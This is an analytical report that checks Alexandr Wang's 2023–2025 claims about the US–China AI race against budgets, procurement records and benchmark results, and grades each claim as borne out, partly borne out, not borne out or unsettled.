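# Alexandr Wang's claims about the US–China AI race, 2023–2025, and how they held up

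## What Wang said, when, and how the claims can be checked

Alexandr Wang, an American technology executive, founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He ran the company, which prepares training data for developers of artificial intelligence, until June 2025. In his last two years there, he became prominent in Washington for arguing that the United States and China are racing for leadership in AI and that the United States could lose. He made this case to two House committees, President Donald Trump, and podcast and conference audiences. He also made specific claims, many of them with numbers, about Chinese spending, models and chips. A good share of these can now be checked against budgets, model releases and company disclosures.

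Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the AI chips and chipmaking tools that companies may sell to China. Wang's own alarm goes back to a tour of Chinese AI companies that an investor arranged, which he dated to 2018 in one testimony and 2019 in another. Every company on the tour worked on facial recognition and surveillance, he recalled in *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the transcript of a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said people had heard his message as hawkish in 2022 and 2023, but by May 2025 he thought it was "somewhat mainstream".

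### What Scale sold, and to whom

AI models learn from examples, and for many tasks people have to make or mark up those examples by hand. Scale sold that work, starting with camera and sensor data for self-driving cars. It then worked with OpenAI on early large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, his written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Wang (2025) listed Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as customers. He also said that Scale paid nearly $500 million in 2024 to the people who produced the data. Scale also sold custom software by then, but Fortune (2025) reported that the data business still made it the most money.

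The US Department of Defense (DoD) was also a customer of Scale, which received a $249 million DoD deal in 2022, according to Transformer. In his testimonies, Wang mentioned other defence work without giving a price: a data system for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, and Thunderforge, a 2025 contract to bring AI agents into military planning. In a statement on a Senate website, Wang also described computer-vision work for several DoD organisations.

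When Wang urged the government to spend on data, he was urging it to buy more of what Scale sold. In January 2025 he told Albergotti (2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*) that Washington put 90% of its AI money into algorithms and 10% into computing power and data combined. He wanted 60% for computing power, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms. By his figures, that would at least triple data's share. Three months later he asked Congress for a National AI Data Reserve, a central store of government data for AI programmes.

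Wang was open about Scale's work with the DoD. He began his 2023 testimony by naming the DoD offices Scale worked with, and Shawn Ryan Show's *SRS #208 Alexandr Wang*, the page for his last podcast as Scale's chief, lists the DoD among its clients. Albergotti considers it a "huge mistake" to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype. Wang argued that Scale could have grown far more easily by serving only private customers, and said that some employees left over the military work. All of that may be true, but it concerns his motives. The commercial interest still matters where a claim is supported only by Scale's own assessment, because nobody independent has checked it.

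Wang left Scale when Meta hired him (Nusca, *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang*, 13 June 2025).

### Compute, data and algorithms

Wang almost always compares the two countries on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, mainly specialised chips and the electricity they use. Algorithms are the models' designs and training methods. Data is the material the models learn from.

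In *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, a podcast interview that ChinaTalk released on 25 June 2024, Wang said developers build an LLM in two phases. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train the model on something close to a download of the whole internet. He called the result "super smart, but not useful". In post-training, they refine the model with a much smaller body of expert material, such as worked solutions, good code and people's ratings of the model's answers. He said most of the progress since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 had come from post-training. He also thought the supply of internet text was running out, a limit the industry calls the data wall. Model-generated text might triple the supply once, he said, but would add little after that. He therefore expected producing expert data to be the hardest part of making AI a "game changer".

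Wang did not always argue that data was the bottleneck. In January 2025 he told Albergotti it was "undeniable" that a country's computing capacity would be directly related to the strength of its AI. In April he told Congress that "the country that wins on data will almost certainly win the AI race". In May, at CSIS, he called the race a "three-variable equation". He never gave the variables weights, so the equation can't show whether a country that leads on one input and trails on another is ahead overall. His comparisons are easier to test one input at a time.

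Some inputs are also easier to measure than others. Analysts can roughly count chips and gigawatts, and they can compare algorithms by how much ability each country's developers get from the same amount of compute. (Wang told ChinaTalk that he assumed as a base case that doubling compute spending would produce less progress in China than in the United States.) Data, the input that Scale sold, has no comparable measure, so a claim to lead on it is the hardest to check. Wang often cited the 22 terabytes that the DoD generates each day, but he also said that most of it goes to waste, overwritten or left on hard drives in closets. In January 2025 he said that the US government held far more data than China's in many areas, and in April he said that China led on data. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because the first was about data a government holds and the second, on the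 most natural reading, was about data it has made ready for training.

### The statements

The table lists Wang's main statements on the race from 2023 to 2025, without verdicts. The House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024) is the official record of the 2023 hearing, and Combs (2025), in *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data*, covered his appearance at a technology fair in Washington. The wording for the Shawn Ryan Show comes from a summary, Shortform's *#208 Alexandr Wang* (2025), which is good evidence for what Wang claimed but not for his exact words.

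| Date | Occasion | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | House Armed Services subcommittee | China is on track to spend about three times as much on AI this year as the US government | House Armed Services Committee |
| 25 June 2024 | ChinaTalk podcast | The best Chinese models are "basically carbon copies" of American ones | ChinaTalk |
| 21 January 2025 | Letter to President Trump and *Washington Post* advertisement | China's AI capabilities are surging, and America risks falling behind | Transformer |
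| 23 January 2025 | CNBC interview at Davos | The Chinese developer DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s, Nvidia chips barred from China | CNBC |
| 9 April 2025 | House Energy and Commerce Committee | China leads on data, the US leads on compute, and they are tied on algorithms | Wang |
| 1 May 2025 | CSIS talk | DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen are "certainly on par with frontier U.S. models", the most capable of the day | CSIS |
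| 4 June 2025 | AI+ Expo, Washington | The two countries are "neck and neck", with China ahead on data | Combs |
| 12 June 2025 | Shawn Ryan Show | Taiwan makes over 95% of high-end chips; China has followed a single AI master plan since 2018 | Shortform |

Wang's assessment changed between 2023 and 2025. In July 2023 he said the United States had an advantage in scientific talent and chips, and a potential advantage in military data. In June 2024 he still expected American researchers to lead on algorithms by default. By April 2025 he rated the two countries even on algorithms and China ahead on data. He presented the 2025 ratings as Scale's own perspective and cited no source for them, although many other claims in his testimony have footnotes.

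### Facts, forecasts, warnings and demands

Wang's statements include factual claims, forecasts, warnings and policy demands, and he made all four kinds at the July 2023 hearing. He said that China had launched more than 79 LLMs since 2020, a factual claim that can be checked by counting the models. He forecast that the Chinese authorities would probably "squash a lot of the technology" because they could not censor it. He warned, "If we don't win on AI, we risk ceding global influence". He also asked Congress to fund new "pathfinder" projects, which are programmes to develop AI for combat.

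Only Wang's claims of fact and his forecasts can be judged outright as true or false. A claim of fact was true or false when he made it, even if nobody could yet tell which, and later events show whether a forecast was right. His demands can't be judged this way, because people who agree on every fact about Chinese spending can still disagree about what Congress should fund.

Warnings sound like forecasts but are harder to check, because a "risk" is consistent with both good and bad outcomes. If the United States keeps its influence, there may never have been much danger, or the country may have been lucky, or Congress may have listened. Wang's warning also applies only if the United States fails to win, and he did not say what winning would consist of.

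A warning can be scored only if it has a date, a measure and a probability. Wang sometimes supplied one of these. On ChinaTalk he said that Americans should start to worry once Nvidia's output of AI chips was no more than about three times Huawei's. This is a measure, but he gave no date and did not say what would follow. His claim about the country that wins on data includes something close to a probability ("almost certainly"), but he did not say how winning would be measured. To take an invented example, a complete warning might be that if Huawei's quarterly output passes a third of Nvidia's by the end of 2026, there is a 60% chance that a Chinese model will top a named benchmark within a year. Even then, a single outcome could not refute a 60% estimate, so a fair score would require a series of such warnings.

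Warnings and demands usually rest on factual claims that can be checked. For example, the case for a National AI Data Reserve relies on the claim that China is ahead on data. If that claim is false, the case is weaker, though the reserve might still be a good idea.

### How the scoring works

Each factual claim needs two checks. The first compares it with the evidence available when Wang made it, from budgets, published benchmarks or press reports, to see whether he had grounds for saying it. The second compares it with what has come out since. Where the two disagree, the later evidence decides the verdict, because the question is whether the claim was true.

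Later evidence can test what Wang said about the current state of the race, but only if it concerns the models that existed when he spoke. If Wang said in May 2025 that Chinese models were level with American ones, a 2026 benchmark of the models from May 2025 is relevant, but a new American model released in 2026 is not. His forecasts can only be tested against what happened afterwards. Where he gave no deadline, as with his forecast about Chinese censorship, the fair test is what Chinese regulators and companies did over the next few years.

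| Verdict | Claim of fact | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The best evidence supports the claim as he worded it, including its number and scope | The event happened, and on time if he gave a time |
| Partly borne out | The direction or a separable part is right, but the number, scope or date is wrong | Events went his way in part, or by clearly less than he described |
| Not borne out | The best evidence contradicts the main point | The deadline passed without the event, or the opposite happened |
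| Cannot be settled | The deciding evidence is secret or missing, or reasonable readings of his words give different answers | The deadline is still ahead, or he did not say what would count |

A claim marked "cannot be settled" may still be true. China does not publish a full account of its military spending on AI, and companies that hold restricted chips have good reason to keep quiet about them, so outsiders may be unable to confirm some of Wang's claims. Scale's own analysis is unpublished, so a claim with no other support stays unsettled, however confidently he made it.

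## Military and government spending, and the call for a national push

In July 2023, Wang claimed that China would spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI." He was comparing two figures from his written statement for the hearing, $14.75 billion for China and $5.5 billion for the United States, which give a ratio of about 2.7. He footnoted both figures, but they measure different things.

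### A market set against a budget

The Chinese number comes from CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a short item in which the Chinese state television channel reported a forecast by International Data Corporation (IDC), an American market research company. IDC was forecasting what all buyers in China, including businesses, would spend on AI, not estimating a government budget. IDC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022), the press release for an earlier edition of the forecast, calls the measure "IT investment" and mentions the growing number of enterprises adopting digital technology.

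The American number is based on the law firm Pillsbury's agency-by-agency review of President Biden's budget request for fiscal year 2024. Pillsbury gave no total, but the amounts it listed, led by $1.8 billion for the DoD and more than $1 billion each for the health and transport departments, add up to about $5.3 billion, so the $5.5 billion looks like Scale's own sum, rounded up. Some of the entries are imprecise, such as the Energy Department's $730 million for AI "and other projects". The amounts were also only requests, which Congress could change.

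Wang therefore compared what all of China would spend with what the US government had requested. If both countries are measured IDC's way, the United States is ahead. China accounted for about 10% of the world total, and JW Insights' *China’s spending on AI systems will pass $26.7 billion by 2026*, which reports IDC's 2022 forecast, ranks it second to the United States.

Read literally, the claim is partly borne out, because "China" can mean the whole Chinese economy and the ratio is close to three. But it doesn't show which government spends more. Later in the same opening statement, Wang left out the word "government", saying that "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China". That version is not borne out. TIME also left the word out when it reported that China was spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools.

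Representative Richard McCormick asked Wang how the countries compared once American private investment was added in. McCormick thought China had no private industry to match it. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Wang agreed that American private investment was "an incredible sum" but gave no figure. He turned instead to military uses of AI and said, "that is where China is investing 3X more". He did not mention that his $14.75 billion figure already included spending by Chinese companies. The omission mattered because the American lead is largest in private investment. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

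### What CSET found about the two militaries

Wang's written statement relied for its military figures on *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of Chinese military purchasing by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He put 2020 AI spending by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, at $1.6–2.7 billion out of a $178 billion budget, and the DoD's at $0.8–1.3 billion out of $693 billion. By these figures, the PLA spent about twice as much on AI as the DoD in dollars. The ratio reaches three only if PLA spending was near the top of its range and DoD spending was near the bottom of its own.

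As a share of its budget, the PLA's AI spending works out to about eight times the DoD's. Wang wrote "ten times", and Defense One (2023) reported his testimony to the committee that the PLA spent 1–2% of its budget on AI and the DoD 0.1–0.2%. The difference is due to rounding, because his figures give 0.9–1.5% for the PLA and 0.12–0.19% for the DoD. Much of the eightfold gap reflects the size of the American budget, which was almost four times China's. If the two militaries had spent the same amount on AI, the PLA's share would still have been almost four times the DoD's.

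Some members of the committee confused shares with amounts. Representative Ro Khanna opened the hearing by correctly describing the tenfold gap as a percentage of military budgets. Representative Elissa Slotkin later described it as "in some cases 10 times, the amount that we are" investing.

CSET's estimate began with 66,207 procurement records that the PLA and state-owned defence companies published between March and December 2020, including 18,354 public equipment contracts. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and removed the irrelevant results. That left 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, or 1.9% of the equipment contracts. The PLA spends about $86 billion of its official $209 billion budget on equipment. The researchers reasoned that if public contracts reflect the PLA's priorities, AI gets a similar share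 of equipment spending, or $1.6 billion.

This is a large extrapolation from little data. Only 205 of the 343 contracts listed a price, averaging $240,000 and totalling about $50 million. The method also assumes that 1.9% of contracts account for 1.9% of the money. CSET called $1.6 billion a floor because it excludes research budgets and secret projects. The upper figure of $2.7 billion comes from an earlier CSET study, which used different documents and covered defence-related AI research in 2018. Its researchers presented that number as a ceiling and added, "possibly much less".

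From these numbers, CSET concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military". Wang left out this conclusion and the figure that explains it: CSET estimated that the US spent another $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The DoD's $0.8–1.3 billion covered only AI, while the Chinese contracts CSET studied covered both AI software and autonomous vehicles, with vehicles making up 35% of them. The table includes the additional American spending, using the budgets Wang cited.

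| | PLA | DoD, AI only | DoD, AI plus unmanned and autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |
| Share of military budget | 0.9–1.5% | 0.12–0.19% | 0.36–0.69% |
| PLA spending compared with DoD | | About 2 times | About 0.6 times |
| PLA share compared with DoD | | About 8 times | A little over 2 times |

Neither American column is a perfect match, because some unmanned systems contain little AI and the difference is often unclear from Chinese contract names. A dollar also buys more in China, which would raise the PLA's real spending. But China's published budget omits several large categories of military spending, so the PLA's true share is probably lower than the table suggests.

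The evidence does not support Wang's "3X" claim, since the researchers he relied on judged the two militaries' AI spending to be roughly equal. It partly supports his claim about budget shares. The PLA probably did devote a larger share of its budget to AI than the US military did, between two and eight times as large.

Higher figures than Wang's had circulated in Washington before. In 2018 a US Air Force general said the Chinese government would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020. MIT Technology Review called the origin of that figure a mystery. The Next Web's *Why China’s ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) quotes CSET's estimate that China's public spending on AI research in 2018 was "on the order of a few billion dollars". CSET's researchers had only "low to moderate confidence" in that estimate.

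### "About 10 times"

In a letter to President Trump, which Scale AI published in January 2025, Wang wrote that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". He gave no source. His "ten times" claim in 2023 had compared shares of military budgets, whereas this one compared amounts of money and covered civilian as well as military uses.

According to FedScoop's *Biden administration requests $3B for federal AI application development, procurement and integration*, President Biden asked for up to $3 billion for agencies' use of AI in fiscal year 2025. Ten times that is $30 billion. IDC expected China's entire AI market, companies included, to reach only about $27 billion in 2026, so by this measure the claim looks impossible.

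But the Chinese state also supports AI through investment funds, state banks and construction projects, and much of that would not appear in IDC's figures as government spending. In 2025, Bank of America analysts estimated that the Chinese government would put up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) into AI capital investment that year. That is well over ten times $3 billion, though building data centres differs from getting government offices to use AI. The claim cannot be settled, because it depends on what Wang meant by "implementation and adoption" and China publishes no total that would decide it.

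The same applies to Wang's claim in his April 2025 testimony that China spends billions of dollars a year on AI-ready data alone, which he attributed to Scale's unpublished analysis of public materials. He also cited a 1.4 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure by the Bank of China, but the figure in the article he footnoted is 1 trillion yuan. That money is a state-owned bank's financing for the industry, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of government budgets.

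### What the PLA buys

Wang also told Congress in April 2025 that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to LLM companies in the first half of 2024. His footnote cites a *South China Morning Post* article about public tenders in general. In *China's public sector accelerates AI adoption in 2024*, Jiang (2024) reported a total of 81 LLM contracts with winning bidders on two Chinese procurement websites. Energy, telecoms, finance and scientific research accounted for 55 of them. One buyer was a district environmental agency in Beijing that wanted help predicting floods. The evidence does not support Wang's claim, which attributes a national total to the PLA.

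But the PLA was buying plenty of AI. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts cover far more than LLMs, including autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and robotics. The 2,090 notices that gave a value add up to $535.5 million. The total value for May to December rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million in 2023 to $183.2 million in 2024.

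The same records give some support to Wang's description of a "whole of country" approach that combines government, industry and the military. McFaul and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned groups and defence-linked research institutes still took 11 of the top 15 places.

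Wang was more accurate in 2023 when he said that the PLA was investing in autonomous drone swarms and in adaptive radar systems to "jam and blind" American sensors. His wording closely follows CSET's summary of *Harnessed Lightning*. The 2020 contracts in that study included orders for air-launched drone clusters, software to control groups of drones, and microwave jamming equipment. Later evidence also supports his statement. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

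It is much harder to tell what the PLA can use in combat. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that a drone may have no autonomy, because a person may be steering it from the ground. The Decoder reported that China showed autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets at a military parade in September 2025, but a parade can't show how well they work. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* describes many Chinese defence experts who, writing between 2020 and 2022, worried that the PLA was behind the United States in putting AI to use.

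Public records also leave out secret contracts, which probably include the largest projects. The records may overstate the role of newcomers, since the PLA publishes many requests to reach companies that have never worked with it. A contract award shows only that the PLA ordered something. The supplier may deliver late or badly, and the unit that receives the system may never train with it.

### What Wang asked for, and what the government did

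Wang's requests widened between 2023 and 2025. At the 2023 hearing he presented a five-part plan called "AI Overmatch", mostly about the DoD. He wanted more investment, a central store of military data, testing of AI systems before use, new combat programmes and AI training for the workforce.

Wang's January 2025 letter covered the whole government. He wanted Washington to spend more than China on putting AI into use, make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, start an energy plan within 100 days, and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for testing AI. In April he also called for the National AI Data Reserve, a single federal standard for AI regulation, and a requirement that every agency start a major programme using AI agents within a year.

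Wang also gave data higher priority during these months. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Scale AI grouped its recommendations under the headings Protect, Promote, Unleash and Innovate, with export controls under Protect. By the April hearing, Wang had replaced Protect with Dominate, a category almost entirely about data, which is Scale's own business.

Some of what Wang wanted was under way before he asked for it. At a 2023 hearing, he noted that the DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office already had a legal mandate to set up a central data repository. Four months before the hearing, the Biden administration had asked Congress to raise the DoD's AI funding from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

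The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, overlaps with Wang's list on energy, testing and government use of AI. It called for a stronger electricity grid, gave NIST a role in evaluating models, and recommended that federal employees have access to the most capable language models if their work would benefit. On data, it proposed high-quality scientific datasets but no central reserve like the one Wang had described. His influence on the plan is hard to judge, because the White House had received more than 10,000 submissions and many other technology companies also wanted more electricity and more government customers.

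Defence spending also shifted the way Wang had urged. For fiscal year 2026 the DoD requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, roughly three to five times what CSET's figures imply for AI and autonomy together in 2020, though the categories differ and the comparison is rough. The DoD also began buying frontier models directly, including through a $200 million contract with the AI developer Anthropic in July 2025. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, talks between them later broke down because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. More money was not enough to put the technology into use on the terms the DoD wanted.

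### Whether there is a race, and to what

Critics of the race argument say China mainly wants to spread today's AI through its economy and government, not beat the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. There is good evidence for this. China's "AI plus" initiative, which Wang cited in April 2025, promotes the use of AI across the country, and the LLM contracts that Jiang counted went largely to ordinary industries. Chinese guidelines on large models in government, which CSET has translated, call for orderly deployment to help staff and improve public services.

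The objection has little force against Wang's 2023 testimony, which was about military use. When Khanna asked him how far away AGI was, Wang called it "an ill-defined concept" and said predicting its arrival often distracted people from the AI already in use. In his 2025 letter, he also complained mainly about the government's slow adoption of AI. Scale told the White House that China had "correctly identified" that the best way to benefit from AI is to use it. So Wang and his critics partly agree about what China is doing.

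Scale's claim that the US government had fallen behind China's in its use of AI cannot be settled without a common measure of use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese state research institute, was more modest about China's progress. It counted at least 56 companies with large models deployed in government, but described this use as "still in its initial exploratory stage". Wang made a similar complaint about Washington in April 2025, when he said that federal agencies had identified more than 1,700 uses for AI but were stuck in research and pilot projects.

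Wang did address more advanced AI in "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. The three argue against a Manhattan Project to build it, because a rival such as China would see the project as a bid for permanent dominance and might sabotage it or start its own.

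The paper's argument conflicts with the language of the January letter, in which Wang asked Trump to "drive the United States toward victory" in an "AI war". The letter's proposals are compatible with the paper, because it asks for data, energy, testing and wider government use, none of which requires a crash programme to build superintelligence first. But if the paper is right that China would react to what it believes the United States is trying to do, talk of winning an AI war could help provoke the reaction that Wang and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

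## Chinese and American models compared

In July 2023, Wang was worried about Chinese military spending and drones, but much less about Chinese chatbots. He told the House subcommittee that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" on LLMs. By April 2025, he called the race "neck-and-neck". Chinese models improved a great deal in those 21 months, so his change of view was reasonable.

### The forecast that China would suppress LLMs

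Wang's early optimism relied on a forecast about censorship. When Representative William Keating asked whether privacy protections put the United States at a disadvantage, Wang replied that democratic values helped, because China would probably suppress much of the technology as "impossible to censor". Representative Nick LaLota asked how the DoD compared with its rivals in using AI, and Wang called LLMs a "jump ball", a basketball term for a ball that neither team controls yet. But according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he expected China to be "more reticent to invest" in them, again because of censorship. The forecast about censorship is much easier to check than the "jump ball" remark, which cannot be settled because neither military publishes how well it uses LLMs.

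China regulated LLMs by licensing them rather than suppressing them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, traces the licensing system to an online portal where companies had to register their recommendation algorithms. Regulators later applied the system to generative AI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that China's AI industry is one of the most heavily regulated in the world and that the government reviews models before their public release.

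Developers released many models under these rules. CGTN's *China tops global AI model count with over 1,500 large models released* (2025) put the Chinese total at 1,509 by July 2025. Some Chinese models were among the best in the world, including DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025), later versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) and Kimi K3 (July 2026). Most of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese labs turned to such models soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A censor would have the most reason to stop open-weight releases, because nobody can supervise what a downloaded copy writes.

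Wang's forecast did not hold up, and he soon dropped the part about investment. In December 2023, he told a Senate forum that China was a "fast follower" on LLMs and was "investing heavily to catch up".

This miss counts against the idea that Wang always chose the most alarming view of China. He underestimated Chinese developers while asking a committee for more AI spending. The mistake was also common. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, another witness, hoped that China's content controls would hold back its AI. But Wang's optimism suited his pitch in one respect. He told LaLota that an American advantage would be "quite durable" if the country built it properly, and he had in mind building it with military data, which Scale prepared.

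### Model counts and computer vision

Wang's figure of "over 79" Chinese LLMs since 2020 comes from a report by Chinese state research institutes, which Reuters covered. Li and Baptista's *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020* gives yearly figures for both countries. China released 2 models in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first part of 2023, for a total of 79. The United States released 11, 30, 37 and 18 in the same periods, for a total of 96. Wang's figure is therefore correct except for the word "over", but he left out the larger American total.

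In December 2023, Wang said that China had 130 LLMs, about 40% of the world total. CGTN's figures for July 2025 also work out at 40%, although the number of Chinese models had grown more than tenfold. The two counts may not define a large model in the same way. Such counts are also a poor measure of who is ahead, because they give a minor university model the same weight as GPT-4.

Wang was more alarmed about computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. At the hearing he said that China had "quickly raced ahead" in this field and that its companies and universities dominated the leaderboards. In his December statement he said Chinese entrants took first, second, fourth and fifth place in a 2022 contest to detect objects in aerial images. He did not name the contest, and his footnote is to the leaderboard for COCO, a general test of finding everyday objects in photographs, so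 readers can't check the placings.

The evidence Wang gave cannot settle his claim that China led in computer vision, "notably facial recognition". Even if the placings are right, they show only that four Chinese teams were good at one task. Neither test measures facial recognition, and the organisations with the best systems may not enter public contests.

### "Basically carbon copies"

In June 2024 Wang was still confident about the US position in LLMs. He told ChinaTalk that the best Chinese models were "basically carbon copies" of American ones, and gave this as his reason for expecting the United States to lead by default. Earlier in the interview the host, Jordan Schneider, had said that Chinese models were "basically as good" as American ones on two public leaderboards. Wang answered, "We're of one mind on this", though he may have been agreeing only with Schneider's next point, that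 the United States should study Chinese AI more closely. The two views are compatible, because a model copied from another can perform as well as it does.

Wang did not say what the Chinese developers had copied. The Chinese company 01.AI clearly borrowed from Meta, building its first Yi model on Llama's architecture. But DeepSeek's researchers developed their own memory-saving design for V2, released a month before the interview, and later reused it in R1. The evidence therefore partly supports the "carbon copies" claim. His conclusion has held up better, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

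### R1, o1 and the claim of parity

In his 21 January 2025 letter to President Trump, published by Scale AI, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been "more than a year behind" in 2023, "but this is no longer the case". DeepSeek had released R1 the day before. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with a preview of o1.

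Two days after the letter, Wang went further in a television interview at Davos. That day, Scale had released Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark it built with the Center for AI Safety from the hardest questions that math and science professors could think of. According to GoTranscript's transcript of the interview, Wang said that no model scored above 10% and that DeepSeek's model was either the top performer or "roughly on par with the best American models", by which he meant o1.

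The exam was weak evidence of overall parity. Every model got at least nine in ten questions wrong, so the best models' scores differed little, and academic questions don't test whether a model can write working software. Wang said in the same interview that it was hard to rank the models because OpenAI's were extremely good at reasoning while Anthropic's might be better at code.

Other tests of the time put R1 close to o1. In DeepSeek's own results, R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American school mathematics exam, against 79.2% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5%. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.1) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (129.8), both on sale at the time, and a little below o3-mini (141.0), which OpenAI released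 eleven days after R1.

OpenAI also had a better model, o3, which it had announced in December 2024 but did not release in full until April 2025. Epoch AI scores o3 at 146.8. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes R1 as "near-frontier", which seems about right.

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, gave a very different estimate that week. "We're probably a year plus ahead in models," she said in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Alphabet CIO Porat Warns US Lead Over China on AI Not Guaranteed*. She thought China was level, or perhaps slightly ahead, in spreading basic AI capabilities. She did not explain how she measured the lead, and may have counted models that American companies had not released.

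Porat's estimate would have looked more accurate a month earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* includes a chart by the researcher yaroslavvb that matches each leading open-weight model with the first proprietary model to reach the same score. DeepSeek's V3 came out almost ten months after its match, Claude 3 Opus, the widest gap on the chart. R1 then came close to o1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, attributes this to DeepSeek switching quickly to reasoning models, which it released sooner than many American companies.

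Wang's claim in the letter that China was no longer more than a year behind held up. His statement at Davos partly held up, because R1 was close to the best American model on sale at reasoning but not at everything, and OpenAI had already shown a stronger model.

### "Neck-and-neck"

Wang repeated the parity claim that spring, when it was less accurate. In his April testimony, he wrote that Baidu's Ernie, Moonshot's Kimi, 01.AI's Yi and Alibaba's Qwen had all followed DeepSeek, "each rivaling" the top American models. He cited a CNBC story about a jump in Baidu's share price after the company released new models. Yi was not new, since Wang had already cited in his Senate statement a November 2023 article about its release. On 1 May he told CSIS that DeepSeek's models and Qwen were "certainly on par" with the American frontier.

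By then o3 was on sale. On Epoch AI's index, it is more than seven points ahead of both R1 and the version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released two days before the CSIS talk (139.4), and its margin of error does not overlap with that of either Chinese model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, is almost five points ahead of them. The May claim does not hold up. The looser claim, "neck-and-neck", partly holds up because the gap was much smaller than in 2023, but the United States was still ahead.

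In his April scorecard, Wang also rated the two countries as tied on algorithms, meaning about equal ability for the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and that xAI's Grok 3 took almost 90 times as many. Grok 3 scored slightly lower. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that used about as much compute as R1 and got about the same score. These results fit a tie better than Wang's 2024 assumption that China would get less from each doubling of compute. But the claim cannot be settled, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for o3 and the estimates leave out failed experiments. His claim that China leads on data cannot be settled either, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

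### How far behind China has been

Analysts usually measure the gap as the time between a US model reaching a level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month maximum is consistent with Wang's statement that Chinese models were over a year behind in 2023.

The result depends partly on which score level is used for the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and four months later a Qwen3 reasoning model from Alibaba passed it with 145.3. But Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, scored slightly below o3's April score, though the difference was within the margin of error.

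The US government runs its own evaluations through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In an early evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading US models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it lagged by about eight months.

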